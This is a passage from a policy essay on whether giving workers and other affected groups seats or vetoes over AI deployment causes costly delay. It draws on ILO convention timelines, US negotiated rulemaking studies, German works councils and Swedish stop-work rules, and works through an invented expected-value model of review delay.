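AI companies work much faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month the Governing Body put platform work on its agenda. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the Conference adopted No. 193. It released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A developer that released a model every five months would release about eight between the agenda decision and the adoption of a typical convention.

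However, a general rule doesn't have to change with every model. A courier's right to an explanation when an app closes her account is the same whichever software made the decision. The ILO's pace would be a much bigger problem if it had to approve each system.

Giving employers and workers seats does not account for most of the time the ILO takes to adopt a convention. Conventions No. 182 and No. 193 each took three years and three months, although delegates adopted the first unanimously and employers and workers fought over the second until the last session. The ILO's practice of discussing a convention at two annual Conferences probably affects the timing more than disagreement does.

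The EU's AI Act took almost as long, although unions had no vote on it. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in June 2024, three years and two months later. The ILO's timeline also starts before anyone has written a draft, whereas the Commission's proposal was already a complete text. The EU has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, the earliest month in which No. 193 could take effect.

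Giving employers and workers seats sometimes delays decisions at the ILO, as when the employers' abstentions delayed the fishing convention. But the two groups can also speed decisions up when they agree, as they eventually did on No. 193.

### What happened when American agencies negotiated their rules

The United States has tried seating affected groups at the drafting stage, through a procedure called negotiated rulemaking. A federal agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, and the committee tries to agree on a draft rule. Agreement normally has to be unanimous, so a single member can block it. The agency usually proposes what the committee agreed on, but it can write its own rule if the talks fail. Either way, it publishes the proposal for public comment, as it would with any other rule.

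Supporters promised that negotiation would save time and prevent lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both claims on all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies completed by the end of 1996. The time from an agency's announcement that it would negotiate to publication of the final rule averaged 835 days, with a median of 651. The Coast Guard took only 179 days for rules on Chicago's drawbridges. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took nearly seven years for rules to protect farmworkers from pesticides, after one party walked out of the talks.

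To find out whether negotiation was faster than the usual procedure, Coglianese focused on the EPA, which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. Its 12 negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days. An earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong had found an average of 1,108 days for 150 of the agency's more substantial rules, so negotiation seemed to save about three months.

Even this saving may come from how the two studies measured time. Kerwin and Furlong used internal files, which showed when work on a rule began, while Coglianese used public announcements. For the four negotiated rules that both studies covered, his method gave an average duration 131 days shorter than theirs. If the same gap applied to all 12 rules, negotiation would have taken about 1,144 days, which is five weeks longer than the usual procedure. By either measure, the difference is small for a process that takes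 about three years.

The procedure did take more work. Officials and outside groups had to prepare, meet and bargain within a concentrated period, and EPA managers reported spending far more time on negotiations than on an ordinary rule. A small claimants' organisation might find this workload harder to cope with than a long wait.

Opponents still challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court. Coglianese estimated that opponents challenged 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991, and 35% of significant rules under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. But 12 rules are too few to show that negotiation encourages lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of a challenge, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about 21% of the time.

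Some of the challengers had no seat in the negotiations. When the EPA negotiated standards for cleaner petrol, it included oil companies, carmakers and environmental groups, but nobody represented the tanker companies that transported the fuel. Their trade association sued because the final rule made them liable if the fuel did not meet the standard. Others sued even though they had taken part. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools, then challenged the rule in court and lost.

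Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed these findings, as Freeman and Langbein (2000) report in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. He thought Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as complete. After correcting these points, Harter calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the negotiators had agreed, so the agency's changes might have provoked the lawsuits.

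Coglianese (2001) replies in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejecting all of Harter's criticisms and accusing him of disregarding basic standards of empirical research. Harter's point about lawsuits is also too sweeping, because Coglianese's earlier study describes outsiders who challenged rules that the negotiators had found acceptable. The dispute over dates is harder to settle, because counting a few months of preparation can decide which procedure looks faster. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, so the two sets of rules may have differed from the start.

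Freeman and Langbein do not see speed as the main benefit of negotiation. They summarise a two-part study of EPA rules by Langbein and Kerwin, which found that participants in negotiations learned more and were more satisfied than participants in ordinary rulemaking. About two-thirds of the more than 100 negotiators interviewed thought their contribution had a major or moderate effect on the outcome. The negotiators named one another as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the EPA.

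People who have spent months on an agreement may overrate the agreement and their own part in it. The study also found that the EPA was about equally responsive to outside groups under both procedures, so greater satisfaction did not mean greater leverage. The negotiators were also poorly matched. When asked what information they needed, business representatives said in 70% of their answers that they already had all of it, while no environmental representative said so.

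Agencies used negotiated rulemaking for fewer than one in a thousand rules between 1983 and 1996. *Reg Neg Redux*, a 2014 reassessment, found that the procedure was still rare but described it as a workable complement to ordinary rulemaking. The American evidence gives little support to the fear that seats cause long delays, at least when the agency can go ahead if talks fail.

### Do works councils keep out new technology?

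A German works council has a much stronger position than an American negotiator because employers need its consent to introduce many systems. If vetoes mainly blocked change, workplaces with councils should have less new technology.

Studies of this question have reached different conclusions. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found in a 2016 survey of German workplaces that those with works councils had less digital technology than similar workplaces without them. But where many employees did physically demanding work, workplaces with works councils had more digital technology, perhaps because employees welcomed machines that made their jobs lighter.

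Belloc, Burdin and Landini examined more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Those with employee representation were more likely to use robots and more likely to use AI software to analyse data. A representative can help a manager by explaining how a job is really done or persuading colleagues that they will not lose their jobs to a robot.

These correlations do not show that representation caused either result. Well-run companies might be more likely to have both unions and robots, and employees may be more likely to want a council when they expect their employer to automate. The German study also compares workplaces at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the council or the technology came first. Neither study measured how long employers had to wait for an agreement, and two factories could have the same robots today even if one bargained for a year before installing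 them.

A change in German law allows a better test, though of seats without a veto. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give employees a third of their supervisory board seats, while small and medium-sized ones founded later did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change and found that worker directors did not reduce investment and, if anything, increased it. Employees with a third of the seats can speak and vote but cannot block a decision, so the finding is good evidence about minority seats but provides little about vetoes.

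### Stopping dangerous work in Sweden

A Swedish safety representative can halt work on her own authority. The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* explains that the threat to the life or health of an employee or hired worker must be serious and immediate. The representative first asks the employer to remove the danger. If the danger isn't removed at once, she can stop the job until the Authority, which inspects workplaces, decides whether it may continue. By law, she doesn't have to pay for the employer's losses.

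Safety representatives seem to use this power rarely, though employers could reasonably fear that a union would use it to win a pay dispute. The Authority appears to deal with no more than a few hundred stoppages a year. Arbetsmiljöverket (2024), as the Authority is called in Swedish, reports 24,787 safety representatives in the unions of one confederation, TCO, and another 14,164 answered a survey for the confederation LO. Even 300 stoppages a year would be fewer than one for every 100 of these representatives.

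Such rare use suggests that representatives do not treat stoppages as an ordinary bargaining weapon. It does not show that each stoppage was justified, or that representatives stop work as often as they should. Some may be afraid of their employer. Others may get a machine repaired just by mentioning that they could stop the job, and the statistics would not record this leverage.

Good evidence of abuse, or of its absence, is harder to find. *Skyddsombud i allas intresse*, a Swedish legal dissertation, analysed 200 cases in which representatives had stopped work and another 200 in which they had asked the inspectorate for a decision. Such cases can show how inspectors respond, but a ruling against a representative does not prove bad faith. She has to act on what she can see at the time, and the employer may have removed the danger before the inspector arrives. To detect abuse, researchers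 would have to check whether overturned stoppages cluster around pay disputes.

The Swedish rule would work well for some AI systems. If a warehouse robot stopped detecting people in its path, a representative could halt it within minutes, whereas a French employees' committee has to persuade a judge to suspend a system. The rule would help less with scheduling software that wears people out over several months, because the threat to health would be serious but not immediate. It would also give no power to benefit claimants, since it protects people at work.

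### When is a delay worth its cost?

A review before deployment is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits people lose while they wait. In a hypothetical example, a system has a 5% chance of causing serious harm that existing checks would miss. A review by affected groups would catch 40% of such cases, and each case caught would save 50 million euros. If the system is sound, it produces benefits worth 200,000 euros a week.

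The expected saving from the review is 0.05 × 0.40 × 50 million, or 1 million euros. There is a 95% chance that the system is sound, in which case each week of delay costs 0.2 million euros, so the expected cost is 0.19 million a week. The review is therefore worth doing if it delays deployment by less than about 5.3 weeks (1 million ÷ 0.19 million).

The answer is very sensitive to the figures. The table changes one of them at a time:

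| Figure changed | Lower value | Longest worthwhile delay | Higher value | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 1.0 weeks | 20% | 25 weeks |
| Share of cases caught | 10% | 1.3 weeks | 80% | 10.5 weeks |
| Saving from each case caught | €5 million | 0.5 weeks | €500 million | 53 weeks |
| Weekly benefit of a sound system | €0.02 million | 53 weeks | €2 million | 0.5 weeks |

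A group that wants a long review should be able to explain why it would catch problems that others would miss. If auditors with the same data would find everything the group finds, the group's review catches no additional problems, so even one day's delay is too long.

The model leaves out false alarms. Suppose the review also wrongly blocks one in a hundred sound systems, each of which would have run for three years. Each mistake would cost 31.2 million euros in lost benefits. The expected saving would fall from 1 million euros to about 0.7 million, and the longest worthwhile delay from 5.3 weeks to 3.7.

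It also ignores the cost of the review and the possibility that somebody would notice the harm soon after deployment and switch the system off. If the harm is easy to reverse, a good complaints system may be better than a long review. But the prospect of a review may make a supplier test its product more carefully, and counting only the cases the review catches would miss this benefit.

Money is also a poor measure if the gains and losses fall on different people. A city might save 0.2 million euros a week by using a scoring model while a few hundred wrongly accused families bore all the harm. Adding the two together would treat the city's savings as offsetting the harm to those families.

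Seats for affected groups slow a decision only if they extend its existing timetable. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its advice about a year before the Smart Check pilot began. During that year, the city could have given the council far more information and a formal vote without delaying the pilot.

### Four ways to limit delay

A deadline is the simplest remedy. With the first set of invented figures, a legislature might allow five weeks for review. But a supplier could then withhold its test results until the fourth week and let the time run out. To prevent this, the five weeks should start only when the group has received everything it is entitled to see, and an independent official should decide when that has happened.

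The law must also specify what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, the company gets certainty, but a group with two part-time staff may lose because it had too many files to read. If silence counts as refusal, the company has good reason to help the group finish its review, but an overworked or obstructive group could block a useful system by doing nothing. Sending unresolved cases to a neutral decision-maker, as Germany does with its conciliation boards, is a sensible compromise. The group gives up its final veto, but the company still has to justify the system to somebody it doesn't control.

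A legislature could also reserve long reviews for risky systems. In the invented example, a 1% chance of harm justifies only one week of delay, but a 20% chance justifies almost six months. For systems that are updated often, the legislature could require a full review of major changes and a quick test of minor ones. Whoever classifies the systems and changes gains much of the power that the group loses. A supplier could call its system low-risk, or divide a major change into several minor ones. Affected groups would therefore need a right to challenge the classification.

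Several veto players cannot decide fast enough in an emergency. Tsebelis notes that governments with many veto players often leave interest rates to a central bank, which can act quickly. Similarly, a health minister could be allowed to deploy diagnostic software during an epidemic without waiting for patients' representatives, and an inspector could be allowed to suspend it.

The minister's emergency power could permanently weaken the patients' leverage if it had no end date. Before deployment, the hospital cannot use the software unless the patients agree. Once the software is running, a veto over changes no longer helps them, because they cannot use it to remove the software. The law could avoid this by making the emergency approval expire after, say, 60 days and requiring the patients' consent to renew it.
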